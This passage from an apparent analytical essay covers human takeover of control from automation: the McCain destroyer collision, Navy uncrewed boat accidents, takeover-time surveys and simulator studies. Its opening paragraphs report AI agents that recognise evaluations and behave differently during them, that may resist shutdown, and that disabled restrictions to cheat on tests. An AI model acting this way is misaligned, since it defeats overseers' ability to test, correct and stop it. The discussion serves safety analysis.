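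Testing may not reveal such resistance. Pistillo and colleagues point out that AI models increasingly recognise evaluations and behave differently during them. Standard alignment evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from models that researchers had trained to be misaligned. An agent that stops on command in every test may therefore still resist in use. Pistillo and colleagues argue that such an agent could also pass its faults on to its successors if it helps to train and evaluate them.

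Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, reply that people can lose control without any AI system gaining it. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. This requires the ability to change goals, a working loop of sensing, deciding and intervening, enough capacity to deal with disturbances, and subsystems whose goals fit the overall goal. The office manager lost control of the trip without any resistance from the agent, because nobody checked the screen for twenty minutes and the agent chose a hotel that did not suit the trip's purpose.

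This definition is very broad. Under it, a manager who cannot find a room because Oslo is full has also lost some control, which is partly why loss without resistance seems so common. Chin and colleagues describe how control can fail, but do not count how often each kind of failure occurs. Their point still holds if control only means being able to intervene, since OpenAI missed warning signs in May and therefore intervened later, although no agent opposed a shutdown.

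An agent can defeat a safeguard even if it does not care about staying switched on. OpenAI attributes the July incident mainly to agents trying to cheat on their tests, and the restrictions were in their way. Better displays and earlier alarms help people recognize when they should intervene, but they do not stop an agent from disabling the override, whatever its reason, so the override has to be inaccessible to the agent.

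### Meaningful human control

A working override does not settle whether a person can fairly answer for what the system does. This question arose in debates about autonomous weapons, where the idea of *meaningful human control* was a response to cases in which nobody seemed responsible for a machine's actions. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, build on two conditions from the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven:

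- *Tracking*: the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people concerned.
- *Tracing*: at least one person who designs or uses the system has a proper moral and technical understanding of it and its possible effects.

A weapon that its operator can switch off at any moment still fails the tracking condition if it does not respond to the difference between soldiers and civilians. The tracing condition is easier to meet than it may seem, because the person who understands the system can be a designer who is absent when something goes wrong.

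Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge criticism that the concept is ill-defined and gives designers little guidance, so they propose four properties that are more practical. For instance, people and AI should have compatible representations of the situation, and the system should have explicit limits on where it may morally operate. Its actions should also be linked to people who are aware of their responsibility.

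The remaining property is that a person's responsibility should match their ability and authority to control the system. It is reasonable to hold the office manager responsible for what happens after the takeover, but much less so for a room booking that the agent cancelled while no one was watching. If a company makes one employee responsible for a thousand agents, that employee won't have time to read what they are all doing, even with full authority to stop them.

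## Two accidents in which control of a vessel passed wrongly

Before dawn on 21 August 2017, the US Navy destroyer *John S. McCain* turned into the path of the tanker *Alnic MC* in the Singapore Strait. Ten of the destroyer's sailors died and 48 were injured. Steering control had moved to the console next to the helmsman's without anyone on the bridge knowing, so the crew thought the steering had failed when it was still working.

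The *McCain* accident is relevant to takeover because the crew of about 300, with no AI steering the ship, faced the same task as an officer who takes over from software. They had to find out where control was and get it back before the ship hit something. They had under three and a half minutes and failed, even though the console they needed was within arm's reach.

The US Navy's *USS Fitzgerald and USS John S McCain Collision Reports* contains a timeline of the accident that is accurate to the second in places. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, gives 27 conclusions in *Collision between US Navy Destroyer John S McCain and Tanker Alnic MC*, and the boating magazine PassageMaker reprinted them.

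### Five stations and two steering modes

Five stations on the *McCain* could control the steering, according to the US Navy. Three matter here: the helm, where the helmsman steered; the lee helm directly beside it, where a second sailor could control the engines; and aft steering, an emergency station near the stern.

According to Soule's *HRO 9k Collision at Sea*, a detailed summary of the NTSB's analysis, how steering passed between stations depended on the mode. In computer-assisted mode, sailors at two stations both had to act to complete a transfer, but in backup manual mode, any station could take the steering without any action or acknowledgement from the station that held it. The Navy describes this as an offer of control that existed at all the other stations. On the *McCain*, the offer was open to four stations at once and never expired. An offer to one named station, with a deadline,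 would have left far less room for mistakes.

The ship's written guidance made computer-assisted mode the normal one, but the commanding officer ordered backup manual at 04:36, as the ship approached the strait. He told the NTSB that he believed it gave a more direct connection between the bridge console and the steering, and that captains of other ships preferred it too. Backup manual was commonly used on the *McCain* and on similar ships. A captain who doubts software may understandably want as little of it as possible between the wheel and the rudder, but backup manual lacked the check that would have caught an accidental transfer.

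Transferring control of the engines normally took more steps than transferring the steering. The gCaptain forum thread *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* quotes the NTSB's description. The sailor giving up control chose the receiving station from a menu and verified the choice, which made an indicator blink on both screens. The sailor at the receiving station then acknowledged and verified the transfer. They had to do this separately for each of the two propeller shafts. A sailor at the lee helm therefore needed a colleague's cooperation to take even one engine throttle, but could take the steering alone.

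### From 05:19 to 05:24

At about 05:19, the commanding officer saw that the helmsman was struggling to hold the course and adjust the speed at the same time. He ordered the crew to leave steering at the helm and move the throttles to the lee helm. Nobody had discussed this change at the navigation briefing the day before. According to Professional Mariner, the sailor who took the lee helm was the main helmsman, who had been about to go to breakfast.

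The table follows the Navy's timeline. Where the timeline reports no new transfer, the previous holder is carried forward.

| Time | Who held the steering | Who held the propeller shafts | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 05:19 | Helm, in backup manual | Helm | The helmsman was holding 1 to 4 degrees of right rudder against the current |
| 05:20:39 | Lee helm, in computer-assisted mode | Helm | The rudders moved to the centre |
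| 05:20:47 | Lee helm | Port: lee helm. Starboard: helm | Both shafts kept turning at 87 revolutions per minute |
| 05:21 | Lee helm | Port: lee helm. Starboard: helm | The helmsman reported a loss of steering, with the *Alnic* about 530 metres away |
| 05:22:04 | Lee helm | Lee helm | The lee helmsman took the second shaft but did not match the throttles |
| 05:22:07 | Lee helm | Lee helm | The port shaft slowed, while the starboard shaft stayed at 87 revolutions |
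| 05:23:01 | Aft steering, in backup manual | Lee helm | One second earlier, the bridge had ordered right rudder |
| 05:23:16 | Helm, in backup manual | Lee helm | The helmsman had the steering back |
| 05:23:24 | Helm | Lee helm | The lee helmsman finally matched the throttles |
| 05:23:27 | Aft steering | Lee helm | Aft steering took control for the second time |
| 05:23:58 | Aft steering | Lee helm | The *Alnic*'s bow struck the destroyer's port side |

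The Navy calls the change at 05:23:27 the fifth transfer of steering, although its timeline lists only four.

The commanding officer had wanted the steering at the helm and both shafts at the lee helm. By this timeline, that arrangement lasted only 11 seconds, from 05:23:16 to 05:23:27. For 77 seconds before the lee helmsman took the second shaft, the lee helm controlled the steering and one shaft while the helm controlled the other shaft, an arrangement nobody had ordered.

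The ship's turn had two main causes at first. When the rudders moved to the centre, they no longer corrected for the current, and the ship began turning to port at about a quarter of a degree per second. The commanding officer then ordered a lower speed, which was a sensible response to lost steering, but the lee helmsman slowed only the port shaft because the two throttles were not linked to move together (*ganged*). The starboard propeller was now pushing harder than the port one, which made the ship turn to port faster. By 05:23:24 it was turning at 0.54 degrees per second, about twice as fast as before.

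### What the crew believed

Nobody established who had transferred control of the steering. Soule reports that the lee helmsman and the boatswain's mate, the sailor supervising the two stations, both said they were transferring control of the engines. The NTSB concluded that someone at the lee helm had probably taken control of the steering, which didn't require a response from the helm.

The helmsman felt the ship stop responding to his wheel and concluded that the steering had failed. An officer ordered him to switch to the spare steering units, the equipment that moves the rudders. He did so within about 15 seconds, but the original units were working, and the lee helm still had control. The officers had accepted his report of a mechanical failure without checking which station was steering.

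The first step in the emergency procedure was for the helmsman to press the emergency-override-to-manual button, which did not require a correct diagnosis. He wrongly believed that this would transfer steering to aft steering. According to Paradies (2019), the other enlisted sailors on the watch believed the same because they had learned it in training.

The officer of the deck, who was responsible for the ship's safe navigation, had a different reason for not using the button. She thought the steering was already in manual mode, so she told the helmsman to go to the next step. As Paradies points out, this was true of the helm station, which no longer had control, but not of the lee helm.

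The NTSB concluded that pressing the button would have restored control and would probably have prevented the collision. If the helmsman had pressed it at 05:21:15, about when he finished switching the steering units, he would have had 2 minutes and 43 seconds before the impact. Instead, the bridge crew sent for people to operate aft steering. The ship had no complete list of who should go there. The first person arrived at 05:21:55, and the crew in aft steering took control 66 seconds later.

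Aft steering then made matters worse. The US Navy found that the aft helmsman took control without checking the rudder position, and that his console was set to 33 degrees left rudder. Soule places this turn to port after aft steering's second takeover, when the bridge was trying to turn the ship to starboard. The bridge had regained the steering only 11 seconds before that takeover. The second takeover came 31 seconds before the impact, and according to the Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'*, the crew could still have avoided the collision half a minute before it happened.

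Two of the transfers therefore moved the rudders. Control engineers avoid this with a *bumpless* transfer, in which the receiving console copies the current setting before it takes over. A bumpless transfer at 05:20:39 would have kept the ship close to its course for longer while the helmsman found out that he had lost control, although it would not have alerted him to the loss. One at 05:23:27 would have left the bridge's attempted turn to starboard in place.

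There was also some confusion about who was giving the orders. The commanding officer began ordering speeds himself without announcing, as Navy procedure required, that he had taken direct control of the ship's manoeuvres. Another officer repeated his order for 5 knots. The bridge team lacked a clear record of which person had control, as well as of which console had it.

The warship's crew switched on the lights that mean a ship cannot manoeuvre, but neither ship radioed the other or sounded the five short whistle blasts that warn of danger. Shephard Media's *'Sudden turn' by US warship led to collision* reports that Singapore's transport ministry counted insufficient action by the *Alnic*'s crew as a contributing factor, but the NTSB found that the tanker's master could not reasonably have recognised the danger in time. The tanker had fewer people on the bridge than company rules required,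 though the NTSB thought that more would probably have made no difference.

### Who or what was to blame

The Navy grouped its findings under training, seamanship and navigation, and leadership and culture, with no separate heading for equipment design. It attributed many of the decisions behind the accident to the commanding officer's poor judgement. Three of his senior officers had recommended calling a larger, specially qualified team to the bridge before the ship entered the busy channel, but he had planned to wait until 06:00. The Navy thought a collision would have been unlikely if he had called the team early enough.

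The NTSB gave the probable cause as a lack of effective oversight by the Navy, which led to insufficient training and inadequate procedures. It listed the use of backup manual mode, the bridge team's loss of situation awareness, and the team's failure to follow the emergency procedure as contributing factors.

The training records support the NTSB's emphasis. Soule reports that sailors could qualify for the helm and lee helm without showing that they could transfer control between stations. The lee helmsman had qualified eight weeks before the accident and was on loan from the USS *Antietam*, which had a different steering system. According to the US Navy, even the senior officer responsible for training standards did not understand how to transfer steering between consoles.

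The crew could not have learned it from the ship's own instructions either, which did not explain how to move steering from one bridge station to another. The system's technical manual did not explain how to link the throttles or what the "ganged" indicator on the screen meant, so it is hard to blame a sailor for missing the indicator. The operating guidance did not warn that some actions unlinked the throttles automatically.

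Tiredness made all of this harder. The 14 people on the bridge had averaged about five hours of rest in the previous 24 hours, and the NTSB considered the lee helmsman in particular acutely fatigued.

The NTSB also found that the touch-screen design had made the crew's errors more likely. In a passage quoted by the military news site Task & Purpose, it called transferring control of each shaft separately "unnecessarily complex" and said that the lee helmsman could not feel on the screen that the throttles were mismatched. With two levers side by side, he could have felt that one was further forward than the other.

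Better displays alone might not have helped. NTSB investigators who visited a similar destroyer could see its propeller speed displays from almost anywhere on the bridge. The *McCain* had many such displays, yet nobody on the bridge recognised that its throttles were mismatched for more than a minute. The executive officer, the second in command, noticed that the ship was slowing less than expected, and the commanding officer responded by ordering an even lower speed. Everyone was occupied with the steering and had no reason to consult the display that would have explained the turn.

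### Remedies and their limits

In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would return its destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm. According to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), crews had overwhelmingly said in surveys that they preferred mechanical controls. Such surveys do not measure how many errors crews make with each design. Physical throttles would have addressed only part of this accident, because the crew lost track of the steering almost a minute and a half before the throttles became mismatched.

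According to Naval Technology, the NTSB recommended that destroyers with this system use computer-assisted steering except in an emergency. One sailor's mistake at a touch screen would then not be enough to transfer control of the steering.

If a transfer of control requires two people, the person who needs control cannot get it when the other has collapsed, is looking elsewhere or has a frozen console. The override button solves this problem by letting one person take the steering at once. A ship can therefore require two people for routine transfers and still allow one person to take control in an emergency, as long as the emergency action is hard to perform by accident and everybody knows what it does. The crew of the *McCain* could transfer the steering by mistake and did not know how to take it back.

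Training helps only while people remember it. Naval Safety Command's *Shipboard Steering Casualties*, a later collection of lessons on real and apparent steering failures, describes the confusion on the *McCain* as being about "who had control of what". It also cites a Navy study that found people tend to return to old habits about six months after a serious accident or scare.

### Uncrewed boats off California

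Two accidents happened in the summer of 2025 while the US Navy was testing small uncrewed boats off California, some of them meant to travel in groups without human command. Much less is known about these accidents than about the *McCain* accident, and most of what is known comes from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The first accident happened on 23 June at about 15:28 in the Channel Islands Harbor Marina. A support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of the harbour when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it, throwing the captain into the water. Rescuers recovered the captain, who declined medical attention.

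DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat* contains the only official explanation in these accounts. A Navy spokesperson said that, according to a preliminary investigation, the boat "received an inadvertent command that turned the engine on". The Navy did not answer questions about whether the command came from a person or a technical malfunction. It also declined to confirm the type of boat, although Reuters identified it as one made by BlackSea Technologies.

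The second accident happened in July, during a Navy test intended to show off the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. Reuters obtained videos of it, which two sources verified. One boat stalled, and as officials tried to fix a software fault, another hit its starboard side, flew over its deck and landed back in the water. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the stalled boat was adrift and that the other approached at high speed. BlackSea built one boat and its competitor Saronic built the other, but Reuters does not say which one stalled.

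| | Towing accident, June | Collision, July |
|---|---|---|
| State of control | Under tow; the engine responded to a command | One boat had stalled; who or what controlled the moving boat is unknown |
| Who was trying to command the boats | Unknown; the command was unintended | Officials were trying to fix a software fault; whether anyone ordered the second boat to stop is unknown |
| Official explanation | An inadvertent command started the engine | None in these accounts; the Navy and both makers declined to comment to Reuters |
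| Unnamed sources | Software failures and human error | Software failures and human error |

The last row relies on one person, whom Reuters describes as having direct knowledge of the matter. This person said both accidents involved communication failures between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. If so, at least two pieces of software helped control each boat, in addition to any human operator, and they could have had different information about what the boat was supposed to do. That would resemble the confusion on the *McCain*'s bridge, but a single anonymous remark is not enough to establish that it happened.

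Reuters also reported, citing two people, that the Pentagon had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomous software for some of the boats. The Pentagon gave no reason, so the pause does not show that L3Harris's software caused either accident. The company said it stood behind the safety of its product.

### Failing to obey and obeying a wrong command

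According to the Navy, the boat under tow received a command to start its engine and carried it out. It would therefore have passed a test of whether it responded to commands.

An "inadvertent command" could still mean several things, none of them established, and each would call for a different remedy. An operator might have selected the wrong boat on a screen, in which case a clearer screen would help. Someone might have sent the command earlier, and a poor connection might have delayed it until the boat was under tow. An expiry time on every command would help with that. Or a program might have sent the command as part of a routine that took no account of the tow, in which case the boat's software would need a signal that the boat was under tow.

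The July collision is harder to classify. The stalled boat might have stopped accepting commands, which would put it close to ISO/IEC's out of control state. It could equally have stopped because its software commanded a stop or because the engine failed. These accounts do not show whether the boat that hit it failed to respond to an order to stop, received no such order, or failed to detect the obstacle. Reuters's reporting falls well short of showing that an AI escaped human control.

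The *McCain*'s rudders also followed the commands they received from whichever console had control, including the aft console when it was set hard to port. The crew did not know which console had control, so they spent two minutes trying to repair steering that worked. The June accident, by contrast, could have happened without any confusion about who had control, because an operator authorized to command the boat could have sent the wrong command.

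A clear display of who had control would therefore have helped the *McCain*'s crew, but it might not have helped the captain of the support boat. That captain was in the most danger, and neither DefenseScoop nor Reuters mentions any way to stop the towed boat's engine from the support boat. A switch that physically disconnects the engine's starter would have kept the engine off no matter who or what sent the command, and the towing crew could have checked the switch by hand before leaving the dock.

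## How long a takeover takes: masters called to the bridge

Some designs for autonomous ships keep a small crew on board who do not have to watch the ship constantly but must respond when the software alerts them. The person who has to take over may be asleep in a cabin, much farther from the controls than the *McCain*'s crew, who lost track of the steering while standing beside the consoles. Many engine rooms already let the duty engineer rest until an alarm sounds.

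Wróbel, Formela and colleagues (2025), of Gdynia Maritime University, used experience on ordinary ships to estimate how long such a takeover takes. *Time Budget for Merchant Ship Control Takeover* treats a crewed ship as autonomous from the point of view of a master who is away from the bridge. A junior officer, standing in for the software, runs the ship without the master's involvement until something goes wrong. The master then arrives without knowing what has happened or how urgent it is, has to find out, and then takes control.

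Forty-seven master mariners (officers licensed to command a ship) completed an online questionnaire that the researchers wrote with the help of experienced masters. Thirty-eight of them had received emergency calls to the bridge, on average about 11 in a career. The questionnaire asked how long they generally needed to reach the bridge and understand the situation well enough to make decisions, and about their most recent and most stressful emergency calls.

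| Type of call | Average time to reach the bridge and understand the situation | Average time budget |
|---|---|---|
| Routine, general estimate | 6.1 minutes | Not reported |
| Emergency, general estimate | 2.9 minutes | Not reported |
| Most recent emergency | 3.2 minutes | 10.3 minutes |
| Most stressful emergency | 3.1 minutes | 8.1 minutes |

The longest general estimates were 10 minutes for an emergency and 30 minutes for a routine call.

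Masters had about a fifth less time in the most stressful cases but did not respond noticeably faster. Wróbel and colleagues suggest that masters hurry to the bridge in any emergency and judge its urgency only once they get there, because explaining everything over the phone would take too long. The researchers conclude that response time hardly depends on urgency. That seems right for the two kinds of emergency, but the masters' estimates for routine calls were twice as long, so masters evidently distinguish emergencies from routine matters.

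### The parts of a takeover

A takeover has to fit between the moment when someone could first notice the danger and the moment of impact. If *D* is the time between these two moments, the takeover succeeds only if

t(notice) + t(reach) + t(understand) + t(decide) + t(ship) ≤ D.

- *Noticing* ends when the officer or the software calls for help.
- *Reaching* the controls includes waking up, dressing and climbing the stairs.
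- *Understanding* means finding out what is happening and how it will develop.
- *Deciding* means choosing an action and giving the order.
- *The ship's response* is the time the rudder and engine need to move the ship out of danger.

The time budget, from the call to the last useful moment for action, is therefore D − t(notice) − t(ship). A slow ship or a late call shortens it. The masters' answers cover the time to reach the bridge and understand the situation and, for the most recent emergency, also to take control. Wróbel and colleagues describe the budget as the time available to avert a hazard. If some masters instead reported the time until a collision, their real margin would be shorter than it appears by t(ship).

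In many of the stressful calls, the officers on watch may have noticed the danger too late. Masters most often gave collision avoidance as the reason for these calls, although they must have dealt with such situations many times before. According to Wróbel and colleagues, this may mean that officers called them too late. If the people on watch do not notice the danger, they may not call at all. IMCA's *Risk of collision with offshore installations from attendant vessels*, a collection of incidents from a trade association for marine contractors, describes a wind-farm vessel that turned onto a collision course with a turbine while two officers were on the bridge. The master, who had come to the bridge for another reason, noticed the danger and took control.

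Designers may also fail to foresee what the software needs to detect. No master mentioned fire when asked why they are usually called to the bridge, but some did when asked about their most stressful call.

### Five minutes at 18 knots

Nine of the 47 masters said they needed five minutes in an emergency, and eight of these had last served on container ships, which are fast. At 18 knots, a ship covers 1.5 nautical miles in that time.

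The distance to another ship can shrink much faster. Suppose a container ship at 18 knots meets a ship coming straight towards it at 12 knots. They approach each other at 30 knots, or half a nautical mile per minute, so a five-minute takeover uses up 2.5 miles. Suppose also that the other ship keeps its course and speed, and the container ship has to start turning while they are at least 2 miles apart. The 2-mile limit is illustrative, as the real one depends on the ships and the weather.

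| Distance when the officer calls | Time budget | Distance left after a 3-minute takeover | Distance left after a 5-minute takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 miles | 8 minutes | 4.5 miles | 3.5 miles |
| 4 miles | 4 minutes | 2.5 miles | 1.5 miles: too late |
| 3 miles | 2 minutes | 1.5 miles: too late | 0.5 miles: too late |

If an officer hesitates for two minutes when the other ship is 4 miles away, the third row applies instead of the second. A master who needs three minutes, the average in the survey, would then arrive too late.

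### Why the average margin can mislead

In the most stressful emergencies, the average time budget was five minutes longer than the average takeover time. Because these are averages, masters may not usually have had five minutes to spare, and some may not have had enough time.

Suppose ten masters each need 3.1 minutes. Eight have a time budget of 9.5 minutes and two have 2.5 minutes. The average budget is 8.1 minutes, as in the survey, and the average margin is five minutes, but two of the ten masters arrive too late. Masters can also be late because they need longer than average. A master who needs 10 minutes, the longest emergency estimate, would be late even with the average budget.

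Counting the successful takeovers would require knowing how long each master took, how much time was available on that call, and what happened afterwards. Wróbel and colleagues report only the averages and do not say how many of the emergencies ended in an accident. Even a complete list of successes would leave some uncertainty about the next takeover, and estimating it would require a statistical test.

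Researchers studying cars have the same difficulty. In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on drivers taking over from automated cars and found that takeover times vary significantly between drivers. A time budget based on the average driver would be too short for many drivers. They discuss adaptive budgets, which change with the circumstances. A ship's software could apply this idea by calling a sleeping master earlier than one already on the bridge.

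### Briefings and alarms

When the master reaches the bridge, the officer of the watch can explain what has happened. In the most stressful emergencies, 27 of 37 masters rated the officer's briefing as effective, nine as partly effective and one as ineffective. Eighteen rated the messages and alarms from the bridge equipment as effective, eight as partly effective and 11 as ineffective.

This matters for ships where software has replaced the officer of the watch, because the person taking over would at first have only the automatic messages. An officer can say that the other ship has ignored two radio calls and that the steering felt slow a minute ago, while an alarm may show only that a ship is getting too close.

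However, the comparison slightly favours the officer, who has usually had time to read the alarms and can include the useful ones in the briefing, while the equipment can't draw on what the officer knows. Bridge alarms are mostly meant to draw attention to a fault or danger, and a display designed to brief a newcomer might do better. Wróbel and colleagues suggest rethinking how these messages work.

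### How far the survey can be trusted

Only 47 people responded to the survey, and 37 of them answered every question, while the world has more than 50,000 merchant ships and probably twice as many masters. The researchers also asked respondents to pass the invitation on, so nobody knows how many people received it or how those who answered differ from those who didn't.

The masters answered from memory, sometimes about events many years ago. Few people check the time on their way to an emergency, and masters may remember responding faster than they did. A master who has had only one emergency call would also have to describe it as both the most recent and the most stressful, which makes the two sets of answers harder to compare.

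It is slightly unclear whether the times include the walk to the bridge. The question was how long masters needed to reach the bridge, so the times should include the walk, but Wróbel and colleagues write in their discussion that they do not. If the walk is included, an operator ashore already sitting at a console could be faster. Wróbel and colleagues also cite earlier estimates of 20 seconds or more, which assume that the person is already in the control room.

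The survey found practically no correlation between experience and response time (−0.007). But everyone in the sample was a master, so this is weak evidence about how masters differ from beginners. Experience may also change how people use the time. Konishi, Fuchi and colleagues (2025), in *Features of the time required by navigator to respond to emergency*, simulated a sudden transfer of control to students, officers and captains, hiding the displays behind a whiteboard until the scenario began. Students and officers who avoided a collision acted fairly quickly, because they thought they had too little time to understand the situation and wanted to gain more time and distance. Captains took longer because they gathered information first.

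A slow response can therefore be a sign of skill, as long as the budget allows it.

### When the ship drives off

For some offshore ships, there are measured takeover times rather than recollections. These ships use dynamic positioning, in which a computer controls the propellers and thrusters to hold the ship in place. In a *drive-off*, a fault makes the ship's propulsion push it out of position. The operator is already at the controls and only has to notice the fault, understand it and act.

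This is particularly dangerous for a shuttle tanker loading oil from a floating production vessel, which is often only 70 to 80 metres away. *Are DPOs overconfident in the technology?*, Fiander's article about dynamic positioning operators, reproduces data on five real drive-offs from a paper by Jan Erik Vinnem and Jayantha Liyanage. Both times in the table appear to count from the start of the drive-off.

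| Initial distance | Operator acted after | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 75 metres | 100 seconds | Collision at 120 seconds |
| 70 metres | 80 seconds | Collision at 140 seconds |
| 80 metres | 50 seconds | Collision at 130 seconds |
| 75 metres | 30 seconds | No collision |
| 70 metres | Probably 40 seconds | No collision |

The operator who acted after 50 seconds still had 80 seconds before impact, but the tanker collided anyway. Either the action was wrong or a heavy tanker needed more than 80 seconds to get clear. If it needed more time, the time budget had already run out when the operator acted, even though a collision still seemed more than a minute away.

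Fiander concludes that operators generally have to react within 30 to 45 seconds to avoid a collision. The five cases fit this conclusion, but they are too few to establish a limit for other tankers, and they do not show how often operators fail. All five operators were also much faster than the masters in the survey, even though only the operators' times include noticing the fault. The operators were probably faster because they were at the controls and had a narrower range of faults to consider.

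Thirty seconds is little time for what the operator has to do. In simulated drive-offs, the first alarms came after 9 to 12 seconds. The operator must then check whether the propeller is running at full power or the display is wrong, and whether the tanker is moving towards the production vessel. The operator may be able to stop the tanker, turn its bow away, or keep the propeller running and steer past. The tanker is also connected to the production vessel by a hose and a heavy rope, which take 42 to 45 seconds to disconnect.

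Fiander tested a delayed response in a simulator. He let the tanker drift from 72 to 45 metres, acted after 106 seconds and narrowly steered past the production vessel. But he knew the fault and his response in advance, so he needed no time to notice the fault, understand it or decide what to do. He thinks a real operator who waited that long would probably have collided.

Hogenboom, Rokseth and colleagues, in *Human Reliability and the Impact of Control Function Allocation*, point out that an operator who waits has more information but may no longer have time to use it. Chen and Moan (2004), in *Probabilistic modeling and evaluation of collision between shuttle tanker and FPSO*, calculated that tanker operators had a high probability of failing to recover from a drive-off because they did not have enough time to start responding. They recommended giving operators more time and helping them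 react faster.

Greater distance gives more time, but less than proportionally. If the faulty propeller accelerates the tanker at a constant rate a, the tanker covers d = ½at², so the time to collision grows with the square root of the distance. Doubling the distance from 75 metres to the 150 sometimes used in Brazil gives about 41 percent more time. If the operator's window grew by the same proportion, it would increase from 45 to 64 seconds. That might have helped the operator who acted after 50 seconds, but not the two who took 80 and 100.

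Operators can also work out beforehand how long they need to end an operation safely. Petroleum Safety Authority Norway's *Report on safe termination of DP operations* presents a method for determining this "time to terminate". A crew that knows this figure can stop loading early if a fault leaves too little margin.

Taking over quickly is no help if the automation can still control the ship. In another incident Fiander describes, a ship working beside a platform lost one of its two stern thrusters. The computer held the ship in position, and there was no urgent need to act. The operator switched to manual control to move away, and the ship drifted into the platform. The switch had reset the thruster commands to zero, so any delay in applying thrust by hand would have let the ship drift. The operator may also have tried to steer from a station that did not have control.

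## Taking over from shore: the simulator experiments

An operator in a remote operations centre is already at the controls when a ship needs help, so nobody has to hurry to the bridge. But the operator knows the ship only through screens and may be watching several ships at once. Data on real takeovers from shore are extremely scarce, so researchers stage takeovers in simulators.

In *Human factor influences on supervisory control of remotely operated and autonomous vessels* (2024), Veitch, Alsos and colleagues had 32 people supervise simulated vessels and step in twice. The first time, the automation detected the danger and handed control to the operator. The second time, the operator had to detect the danger and take control unprompted. Veitch and colleagues call only the second event a takeover, although the operator gains control in both.

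*Analysis of human errors in human-autonomy collaboration in autonomous ships operations* (Cheng, Veitch and colleagues, 2024) describes the set-up and analyses the collisions. Its data come from a larger experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU). The number of participants and nearly all the factors match, so this is very probably the same experiment.

### A ferry stops in the wrong place

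The experiments used a virtual copy of milliAmpere2, a passenger ferry that NTNU built to cross a 100-metre canal in Trondheim by itself. The ferry is 8.4 metres long and moves at 3 knots. The operators watched the virtual ferry on screens and had a joystick and a panel for switching between automatic and manual control.

When a boat came within 40 metres, the ferry correctly slowed to a full stop to let it pass. This left the ferry in the path of a second boat, approaching at about 5 knots, which the software could not handle. The second boat would hit the ferry unless the operator intervened.

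The researchers varied five factors. The results below are those of Veitch and colleagues.

| Factor | Settings | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Navigators or gamers | Both had useful skills, and neither group did better |
| Monitoring before the event | 5 or 30 minutes | Affected boredom, with minor effects on performance |
| Number of vessels | One or three | Worse performance with three |
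| Time available | 20 or 60 seconds | Worse performance with less time |
| Decision support | Available or not | Worse performance without it |

Cheng and colleagues found that available time had the strongest effect on takeovers, followed by task complexity and the presence of a warning. They measured the time from the second boat leaving its berth to the operator switching to manual control, as well as the distances to both boats. They also asked the operators whether they had noticed the danger in advance and had a plan for avoiding it.

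In the 20-second setting, operators had less than 20 seconds to take over adequately. Cheng and colleagues rated a takeover as adequate only if both boats were still farther away than the combined length of ferry and boat, 15.4 metres. At 5 knots, a boat covers about 51 metres in 20 seconds, so one heading straight for the stopped ferry comes within 15.4 metres after about 14 seconds. Before then, the operator had to notice the boat, understand that the ferry would not avoid it, and press the button.

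In ten sessions, the collision happened before the operator took control, and in three it happened afterwards. If all 32 people contributed both of their events, there were 13 collisions in 64 attempts, or about one in five. In most of the collisions, therefore, the operator had not taken control in time, and operators who did take control usually avoided a collision.

Cheng and colleagues also built a Bayesian network, a model that calculates how likely each kind of failure is under given conditions. For the complex task, it gives a 31 percent chance that the takeover fails and a 15 percent chance that the operator fails to steer the ferry safely. These figures rest on very few cases. Three factors significantly affected the takeover time, and their settings can be combined in eight ways. If the 64 attempts were spread evenly, each combination occurred eight times, and one more collision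 would raise the estimated risk for that combination by 12.5 percentage points.

### What 32 people can show

Five factors with two settings each give 2⁵ = 32 combinations, one for each participant. Such an experiment can still work because researchers compare halves of the whole group, such as the 16 people who had 20 seconds and the 16 who had 60, while the other factors balance out.

This is an efficient way to find large effects but a poor way to rule out moderate ones. If individual results vary with a standard deviation of σ, the difference between two groups of 16 has a standard error of

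σ√(1/16 + 1/16) ≈ 0.35σ.

An experiment of this size has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of roughly one standard deviation (about 2.8 times the standard error) at the usual 5 percent significance level. It would miss a difference half as large about seven times in ten. These are rough figures for a simple comparison, and a design that uses two events per person can detect somewhat smaller differences.

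The result for navigators and gamers is therefore weak evidence that seafaring experience makes no difference. The task also gave the navigators little chance to use their experience. Eleven of the 16 held the highest class of Norwegian certificate, which has no tonnage limit, but they were steering an 8-metre ferry with a joystick. Their knowledge of how momentum carries a heavy ship through a turn would have mattered more on a tanker.

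The preprint *Human Factor Influences on Supervisory Control of Remotely Operated and Autonomous Vessels* (Veitch, Alsos and Cheng, 2023) reported that background did affect performance in combination with the number of vessels and decision support, and that this favoured gamers. The published version drops that claim. Caution was justified, because testing five factors and each of their ten pairs means 15 tests. If none of the effects were real and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one "significant" result would still be 54 percent.

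The preprint also reported that long monitoring affected performance in combination with time pressure, and Cheng and colleagues found something similar for boredom and available time. Both results probably come from the same 32 people, in which case the second doesn't independently confirm the first. A bored operator could plausibly need a few extra seconds, which would matter when there are only 20, but showing this would take a new group of participants.

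Half an hour also gives operators less time to get bored than a four-hour watch, and a real operator might go weeks without having to intervene. Porathe, in *Alarm and hand-over concepts for human remote operators of autonomous ships*, expects operators to lose skills and "ship sense" if mature automation seldom needs them. Thirty minutes of monitoring cannot reproduce that loss, especially in participants who know they are in an experiment and that something will probably happen.

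The two events are also hard to compare with each other because the handover came first. By the second event, everyone had practised and had just learned what kind of danger to look for, which would make it easier to detect the next one unaided.

### Several ships at once

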